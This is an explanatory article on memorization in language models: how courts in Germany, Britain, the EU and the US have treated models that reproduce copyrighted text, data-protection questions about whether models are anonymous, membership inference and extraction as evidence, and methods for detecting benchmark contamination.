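The two tests can produce different results for the same book. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition would cover close to the 68.5% that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized. Under the narrower test, even the 12.3% that was almost certain to appear within 100,000 attempts per passage might not count, because a court could well decide that so many attempts are not straightforward. *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would probably count as copied under either test.

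The narrower test sensibly excludes passages that would take longer than the age of the universe to extract. But its result can change while the weights stay the same, since a model may start to count as containing a copy once someone publishes a better prompt. A filter that blocks recitation causes a similar problem, because the model could pass the test with the filter on, yet its weights would be a copy for anyone who downloaded them. It seems better to test the model without its filters when the dispute is about the weights, and with them when it is about what users receive.

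Some writers deny that weights can be copies. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that encoding information about training data does not make a model a legal copy. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, argues that training encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* similarly holds that a trained model contains no copies as such. The argument from patterns is weak because a detailed enough pattern can specify a single document word for word. But a high memorization score can't establish infringement, since models also memorize telephone numbers and lists of dates, which copyright does not protect.

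### Lyrics and recordings in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific training texts, only what they learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for what they ask the models to write.

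On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics and reasoned that the matches were too long and complex to be coincidences. It concluded that the weights and the outputs both contained reproductions, and that OpenAI was responsible for both. EU law lets people copy works to analyse them by computer unless the owner has opted out, but the court held that this text and data mining exception does not cover lyrics that remain in a model.

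The court's reasoning resembles the inference that a model has stored a text if it reproduces a long passage exactly. This inference is strong for song lyrics, which are hard to predict, provided that ChatGPT did not look them up online. We can't tell from the outputs which website the model learned the lyrics from, but this hardly matters if the issue is whether the model contains the song, because a copy of a copy still reproduces the work. It would matter if GEMA had needed to prove that OpenAI used a particular website.

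GEMA also sued Suno, an American company whose model generates music from written requests. Suno has about two million paying subscribers (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). On 31 July 2026, the same court ruled that Suno had infringed composers' rights and must pay damages. World IP Review's *Music rightsholders win key victory against Suno AI in Germany* lists Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" and Alphaville's "Big in Japan" among the songs the court found Suno had copied.

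According to an analysis published by Conventus Law, the court defines a work as memorized if the model's parameters take over at least part of the content itself, beyond the patterns and correlations that a model normally extracts. The copy need not be exact, because audio models discard detail by design. The nature of the content taken over matters more than the amount. This relaxes the position in the OpenAI case, where the court had described the lyrics as taken over "completely". The definition also seems broader than Cooper and Grimmelmann's, which requires a near-exact copy.

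Suno argued that its model lacked the capacity to store its training data. The court replied that GEMA's claim concerned only six works and that research links retention to how often a work appears in the training data. The reply is sound because a model too small to hold all its training data can still hold any particular work.

The Suno definition is harder to apply to a borderline case because it requires knowing what a model would "normally" extract. Thousands of pop songs share a few chord progressions, so a model could produce one of those progressions without having stored any particular song. The Wikipedia and book experiments dealt with a similar problem by measuring how well a model predicts comparable text it never trained on. An expert witness in a music case could do the same with songs recorded after the model was trained.

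Both judgments come from a court of first instance, so higher courts may still take a different view.

### Stable Diffusion in London

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite result. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the trial Getty dropped its claims about training and about outputs that copied its photographs, partly because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. That left a claim that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there.

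Judge Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy, but held that it must contain, or have once contained, a copy of the work. Training on Getty's pictures had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but the weights had never stored the pictures, so they were not an infringing copy. Getty later received permission to appeal on this point.

The judgment is weaker evidence against the Munich view than it seems, because Getty had not argued that the weights contained its photographs. It argued that a model could be an infringing copy because making it had involved copying. Smith therefore had no extracted photographs to consider, whereas the Munich court had lyrics that ChatGPT had written out. The courts may have reached different results more because of the evidence in each case than because of differences between German and English law.

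Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim, because some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with Getty's watermarks. Like the licence header, a watermark occurs in thousands of files, so a model can learn to reproduce it without storing any of the photographs that carry it.

### The opinion in *Like Company*

The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on generative AI. In its first case on the subject, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, brought a claim against Google. Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advocates general, gave the judges non-binding advice on the case in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026).

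The case began with an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarize it. According to Rijo (2026), *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article mentioned no such pool, and the figures were inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

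Szpunar advised the court not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because the publisher relied on a special right over the online use of press publications, which in his view does not cover training. He discusses training anyway, for completeness, and concludes that it involves acts of reproduction. He considers the trained model separately from the copying before and during training. But he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are only provisional, so the opinion does not settle whether weights can be a copy. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds that in Szpunar's view the exception for text and data mining generally permits training. That need not contradict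 the Munich court, which objected to what the model retained.

Szpunar thought the relevant claim was the one about Gemini's answers. Gemini can fetch web pages while answering, so even a word-for-word copy of an article would be weak evidence that the weights contain it. Testing the weights would require turning off retrieval. Szpunar proposed that an answer may reproduce an article if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. An answer can also infringe if the chatbot bypassed a paywall or another effective barrier. An answer that only reports the facts does not copy protected expression. By these standards, Szpunar thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe.

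An edit-distance score is not enough for this test, because Szpunar does not treat paraphrase as automatically safe. An auditor would also need to check whether the answer keeps the article's way of telling the story and whether readers still have a reason to visit the site.

At the hearing, one of the judges asked whether Google acknowledged the risk of textual memorization, Hong reported for Courthouse News. Google's lawyer said that memorization could not be completely ruled out in statistical systems, but that there was no evidence the model had reproduced specific articles. The court has not yet ruled.

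### Recited text in American fair-use cases

Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and report that American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. However, two rulings from June 2025 took recited text, or the lack of it, into account in deciding whether training was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

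In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of the authors' books, but still held that training was fair use. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave infringing text to users, and Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public. Alsup noted that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. Under this reasoning, showing that a model's weights store a book does not by itself defeat fair use.

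In *Kadrey v Meta*, Meta's expert used prompts designed to make Llama recite the plaintiffs' books and never got more than 50 words from any of them. Judge Vince Chhabria therefore gave little weight to the argument that Llama could replace the books by reciting them, and he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. The expert's result agrees with the book experiments, which extracted almost nothing from Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but it covers only the books in the lawsuit. Tests of Llama 3.1 70B on books by J. K. Rowling, who was not part of the case, could have produced very different evidence.

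The New York litigation against OpenAI could address recited text more directly. In 2025 the court refused to dismiss claims that some of ChatGPT's outputs were substantially similar to the plaintiffs' works. One was a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*, so a retold plot may be enough to support a claim even if no sentence matches. The judge did not decide that the summary infringed. The defendants' motions for summary judgment on fair use were still pending in late October 2026, when the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, filed a brief opposing them.

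### When a model is anonymous

EU data protection law applies to information about identifiable people, however it is worded. If a model is anonymous, the law does not apply to the model itself, and a person cannot demand that the company erase their data from it.

In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected the view that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. A regulator has to consider each model separately. For the model to count as anonymous, two things must be very unlikely, considering all the means that someone could reasonably be expected to use:

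- that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
- that anyone would obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The Board explicitly includes extraction that succeeds only some of the time. It also expects developers to document how they selected and cleaned the data, and how well the model resists attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction. A few months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that language models do not store personal data, because they hold only fragments of words and the relations between them. Researchers have extracted telephone numbers and addresses from GPT-2, which is difficult to reconcile with that view.

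The more users a model has, the smaller the probability of a leak has to be. Suppose an ordinary prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a particular person's telephone number. One user will almost certainly never see it, but a service that answers two billion prompts a day would reveal it about twice a day. A low average rate doesn't protect everyone either. A model that reveals details of only 0.001% of the 100 million people in its training data still exposes 1,000 people.

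A privacy audit should look for facts as well as wording. The models that Krishnan and colleagues trained to answer "I don't know" still completed biographies with the right employer. An auditor who only asked direct questions, or only looked for exact sentences, would have passed them. The auditor also has to allow for guessing, since a model that names Paris as a French person's home may have memorized nothing about that person.

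### Membership inference as evidence

Auditors can use membership inference to test whether a developer trained a model on a particular text. The usual method computes a score for the text, such as the model's loss on it, and treats an unusually low loss as evidence of training. But the loss can also be low because the text is easy to predict or because the model trained on quotations from it. The test therefore depends on an accurate estimate of what the loss would have been if the model had not trained on the text.

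The signal can be tiny for a text that appears only once in the training data. In the largest Hubble model, a book passage that the researchers had inserted once had a lower loss than a left-out passage only 53.9% of the time. If both groups' losses follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the left-out passages will flag about 6.6% of the inserted ones. A positive result should then raise the probability that the model trained on a passage from 50% to about 57%, for someone who started with even odds.

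An author can combine the scores of many passages from one book, which helps if the errors in those scores are independent, but the errors often share a cause. For example, all the passages in a historical novel may be easy to predict because the author writes in a conventional style. Adding more of them would then make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The best comparison would be the same author's unpublished writing from the same period, which few authors have enough of. Newer books are easier to find, but they can differ in subject and vocabulary, and a test may only detect the difference in date.

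Comparison models not trained on the text can reduce this problem. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper found that, even with many such models, membership inference had limited success in realistic conditions, and many verdicts on individual texts changed with the randomness of training.

A random string avoids most of these difficulties. Before publishing a web page, its owner could choose one string at random from a million and add it to the page. A model that wasn't trained on any copy of the string would have a one in a million chance of giving it a higher probability than all the other 999,999. The owner has to plan ahead, though, and the model may not have memorized a string that appeared only once in its training data. A positive result also wouldn't show whether the developer took the page from the owner's site or from somebody who had copied it.

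Once the parties to a lawsuit must disclose documents, records of the training data are usually much better evidence than any of these tests. In *Kadrey*, for instance, nobody needed membership inference to establish that Meta had used the books.

Whether someone's record was in the training data can itself be private. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. A membership test that is too unreliable to prove a copyright claim may still be accurate enough to do harm, especially if it correctly identifies a few people with high confidence.

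### What a failed extraction shows

A developer may respond to a copyright claim by saying that nobody has made the model recite the work. How much this proves depends on what they tried. If an auditor runs one prompt 1,000 times and never gets the passage, the probability of getting it on each attempt could still plausibly be as high as about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000), because a passage with that probability would fail to appear in 1,000 attempts about 5% of the time. The failures therefore can't rule out a probability of 0.1%, at which a service with many users could produce the passage often.

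The bound also applies only to that prompt, and a longer prompt may succeed, as it did for much of *Beloved*. A commercial service may refuse to continue the text or block the output. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that such guardrails can prevent extraction from a model that has memorized the text.

An auditor with access to token probabilities can calculate the chance that a model will produce each passage, instead of waiting for the passage to appear in samples. This removes the uncertainty from random sampling, but the result still depends on the prompt. Showing that neither a text nor any close variant was in the training data would be more convincing evidence that the weights do not contain the text than a low probability.

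A failed search is better evidence under the test that Lemley and Cooper expect courts to use. If skilled researchers have tried many long prompts without success, extraction is evidently not straightforward, even if the text remains encoded in the model. The same failure is much weaker evidence under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which includes reconstruction by methods that perhaps nobody has tried yet. A failed search supports a developer's claim of anonymity only if it included the methods that a determined outsider could reasonably be expected to use.

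### Choosing a measure

The next table matches common legal questions with suitable evidence and the access it requires.

| Question | Suitable evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on this file? | Training records; failing that, a random string planted in the file beforehand | The developer's records, or token probabilities |
| Do the weights contain this work's wording? | Probability of exact and near-exact passages, compared with similar unseen text | Token probabilities and suitable comparison texts |
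| Can users readily obtain the work? | Repeated realistic prompts, with filters on | The service as the public uses it |
| Does an output copy the plot or characters? | Comparison of events and characters, checked by human readers | The output and the work |
| Did the model need this document to produce the output? | Models trained without it, and without its copies if the question is about the wording | Training data and enough compute to retrain |
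| Can anyone obtain a person's details? | Questions and incomplete texts in many wordings, compared with guesses about similar people | The service, and the weights if outsiders can get them |

The table omits influence functions because a high score does not establish that the model needed the document. It also omits counts of stored bits because the two sides would first have to agree on a reference model.

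A novelist with only an ordinary chat account can get strong evidence of memorization if the model reproduces several pages of their book with web search turned off. If the model reproduces nothing, the novelist has learned little about its weights and would need token probabilities or the developer's records to learn more.

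## Whether a test score reflects recall or skill

People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. If those problems were in a model's training data (researchers call this contamination), the model may score well by recalling the answers, without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, for some tasks, every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it, partly because the tests checked for details that the problem statement left out. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best models' pass rate on that benchmark's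 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months, but that increase alone doesn't show how much the models' programming improved.

Practice on similar problems can also raise a model's score, even if it has never seen the test problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of one kind with a model that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. A high score can therefore reflect recall, narrow practice, broad skill or a mixture.

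### What contamination does to a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero.

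Sampling tokens instead of decoding greedily also reduced the scores of heavily contaminated models, by a factor of up to 40. But these models had at most 344 million weights and could hardly do the mathematics, so they could score only by recall. A larger model may recall some answers and work out others.

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, varied how strongly training pushes a model to memorize, while keeping the architecture, data and other settings fixed. They used the loss

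loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss multiplies the model's raw token scores by ten before turning them into probabilities. If there are two candidate tokens and the correct one trails by 1, the ordinary loss is 1.3 and the sharpened loss is 10. A higher α therefore penalizes a model much more for not ranking the correct training token first.

Researchers put 50 questions from each of five benchmarks, with their answers, into the training data and left out another 950 from each. They trained six kinds of model, with 82 million to 27 billion weights, at six values of α. Accuracy on the inserted questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The fitted slopes correspond to gains of about 3 to 38 percentage points between α = 0 and α = 1. Accuracy on the left-out questions hardly changed.

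A gain of 20 points on 50 leaked questions raises the score on all 1,000 by only one point. If half the questions had leaked, the same gain would raise the score by ten points without any improvement in skill. The experiment doesn't completely isolate memorization, because even at α = 0 the models trained repeatedly on the inserted questions, and a higher α also made their outputs less varied.

### Searching the training data

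If the training data are public, an auditor can search them for the test problems. A higher score on the problems that appear there than on those that don't would indicate recall if the two groups were equally hard, but they may not be. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that easier problems from the programming site Codeforces were more likely to have equivalents in the training data.

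Finding no match in the training data is also weak evidence, because a search for shared wording misses paraphrases. Spiesberger's team looked for reworded equivalents of test problems in all of Olmo 3's later-stage training data and 1% of its initial training data. They found equivalents for 76% of the Codeforces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. None of the standard filters they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

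They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on those questions and to 87.3% on the other half. Fine-tuning on reworded equivalents worked about as well as using exact copies. The gain on the other half can't come from recalling answers seen in fine-tuning. But accuracy on a second reasoning benchmark didn't improve, so the model may have learned something that helps only with MuSR's style of question. That benchmark is a poor comparison, though, because Olmo 3 did barely better than guessing on it throughout.

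### Problems from before and after the training cutoff

When the training data are secret, an auditor can compare a model's scores on problems published before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. Lower scores on the later problems suggest recall of the earlier ones, but the later problems may also be harder or cover newer topics.

Whether scores drop after a model's training cutoff depends heavily on the form of the questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, used a language model to write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.19 percentage points higher on papers from after their cutoffs. But when the researchers blanked out words in papers' abstracts for models to fill in, accuracy was lower after the cutoffs, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models and 0.7 to 2.3 points for three others.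 Rewriting the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, also removed a drop that earlier researchers had found.

One explanation is that the models memorized the papers' wording, which helps them fill in a blank but not answer a new question. Another is that questions based on the later papers were easier, which hid the effect of contamination. The researchers warn that the lack of a drop doesn't rule out contamination.

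Asking a model to complete the text of a problem gives stronger evidence. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The model wrote the remaining 40% exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and gave the correct answer for 53.6% without seeing the full question. On a newer benchmark, the figures were 0% and 2%. The newer problems might have a lower score because they are harder, but that wouldn't explain how the model could write out the missing text of the older ones. Even so, a model that has stored a problem may also be able to solve it.

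### Altered problems

An auditor can also change a problem slightly and see whether the model still answers correctly. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model that recites should keep giving the old answer when an edit changes the problem's meaning, and may fail when an edit changes only the wording.

A model can score lower on altered problems for reasons other than memorization. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers change a problem's mathematical constraints. The new numbers may also be harder to calculate with, and a model can lose accuracy in arithmetic while still reasoning correctly. This happened to one model after researchers removed rarely used directions from its weights.

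Suppose three models attempt 100 published problems and then the same problems with new numbers. The comparison model never trained on the published problems. The scores are invented.

| Result | Model A | Model B | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the originals | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| Correct with new numbers | 86 | 45 | 57 |
| Gave the original answer to the altered problem | 1 | 38 | 0 |

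The comparison model's score falls by 3 points, which suggests that the new numbers make the problems slightly harder. Model A's score falls by only one point more, so its original score mostly reflects a method that works with other numbers. Model B's score falls by 45 points, and difficulty explains only about 3 of those if the new numbers affect both models equally. Its wrong answers are even stronger evidence of recall, because 38 of the 55 are correct answers to the original problems, which an arithmetic mistake would rarely produce.

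*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on altered versions of 279 of the hardest MATH problems. Mathematically trained annotators wrote two versions of each problem, one that the original method could solve and one that needed a new method. The table gives accuracy for three of the models.

| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
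| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath 13B, problems from MATH's training set | 32.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| MetaMath 13B, problems from MATH's test set | 5.2% | 7.8% | 7.0% |

MetaMath did much worse on the same-method versions only when the originals came from the training set, which is a clear sign of recall. The lower scores in the last column are harder to interpret because those problems are more difficult by design.

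The researchers examined 20 errors from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorized methods. One original problem asks how likely it is that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit in consecutive seats, and the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three speak in a random order, and the second speaker must sit next to both of the others. If the three are in consecutive seats, the middle person speaks second in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude sometimes ignored the order and answered 1/12, which could be a remembered solution or a misreading.

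Newer models do better on these problems. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the same-method versions and 84% of the new-method ones. The techniques it used also differed more from those in its original solutions when it solved the new-method versions, so a lower score doesn't mean that the model just reused the old method.

Remembered facts can also interfere with reasoning. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in documents with invented ones and tested nine models on reasoning questions about them. All nine did significantly worse when the change altered the correct answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. If unfamiliar names were the only problem, we would expect more than three models to do worse in the second case.

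*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model's written reasoning can hide a memorized answer, and tests models with the reasoning cut off. A model that answers correctly without written steps may have recalled the answer, but it may also have worked it out internally.

### Sensitivity to rewording in code models

In April 2026, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, applied altered-problem tests to eight open code models and 19 benchmarks. The tasks included writing programs, repairing them, writing tests and finding security flaws. The researchers made five increasingly altered versions of each problem by paraphrasing instructions or giving variables random names, neither of which changes the correct solution. They then calculated

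sensitivity = largest fall in performance from one version to the next

Suppose one model scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.30 on the original and its five altered versions. Its sensitivity is 0.50. Another model falls from 0.90 to 0.30 in equal steps and has a sensitivity of 0.12. The measure is based on the assumption that recall fails suddenly, while performance based on general knowledge declines gradually.

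StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most of the program-writing benchmarks. StarCoder's high sensitivity is good evidence of memorization because its documented training data include APPS. Sensitivity was generally higher when models wrote tests (0.4 to 0.7) than when they summarized code (below 0.3).

Sensitivity was unexpectedly low on two benchmarks that researchers had suspected of contamination. It was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks. On CVEFixes, which contains security fixes, it was below 0.1 for every model. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to generalize from these data.

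The low sensitivity scores are weak evidence against contamination. A model that recognizes a well-known bug under new variable names can still recite the published fix. The researchers acknowledge that many copies of a problem may teach a model to tolerate small changes to it. A model that does badly on every version would also score low, because its performance has little room to fall. High sensitivity is ambiguous too, since a model may fail on a reworded problem because it lacks the knowledge needed to solve it.

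### Facts that a model can recall but not use

A model can also store a fact and still fail a question that depends on it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (July 2026), Dai, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on biomedical and academic facts that were largely new to the models. Two of these facts were that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos.

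After fine-tuning, the models recalled 97% to nearly 100% of the individual facts, but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that chained two facts together. They correctly answered 77% to 98% of the questions that asked which item two facts had in common. The answer to such a question is often also the answer to the memorized questions, so recall may account for part of that success.

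To test whether the model contained the missing information, the researchers copied its internal representation of the first item in the question from one layer to another. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on chained questions rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 12.4% to 50.4%, compared with 19.4% when they copied the representation of an unrelated fact. These figures are an upper limit on what moving the information can achieve, because the researchers chose the layers by checking which gave correct answers. They suggest that fine-tuning stores facts in early or late layers, while the reasoning happens in the middle ones.

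The researchers also developed a training method that makes the middle-layer representation more like a later one. It nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions for two Qwen models and raised it by about 20% of its previous value for two Llama models, without reducing recall. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model can reason with a fact because it answers a direct question correctly, or that it hasn't stored the fact because it fails a reasoning question.

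### New problems

An auditor can rule out recall of a published answer by using newly written problems. A much lower score on these than on published problems meant to be equally difficult suggests recall, but it could also mean that the new problems are harder or have an unfamiliar format. A high score on new problems can still come from narrow practice with the same type of question.

Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 on randomly generated arithmetic expressions. Its accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps increased, as one would expect if the model was calculating. They then used the problems to investigate the strange finding that training Qwen with random rewards improved its score on MATH-500. On the generated problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. This suggests that training with random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorized answers, although MATH-500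 also differs from plain arithmetic in other ways.

An unsolved problem is an even clearer test. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Nobody had published a disproof, so the model can't have recited one. It may still have used techniques stored from published mathematics, and one success doesn't show how often it can solve other open problems.
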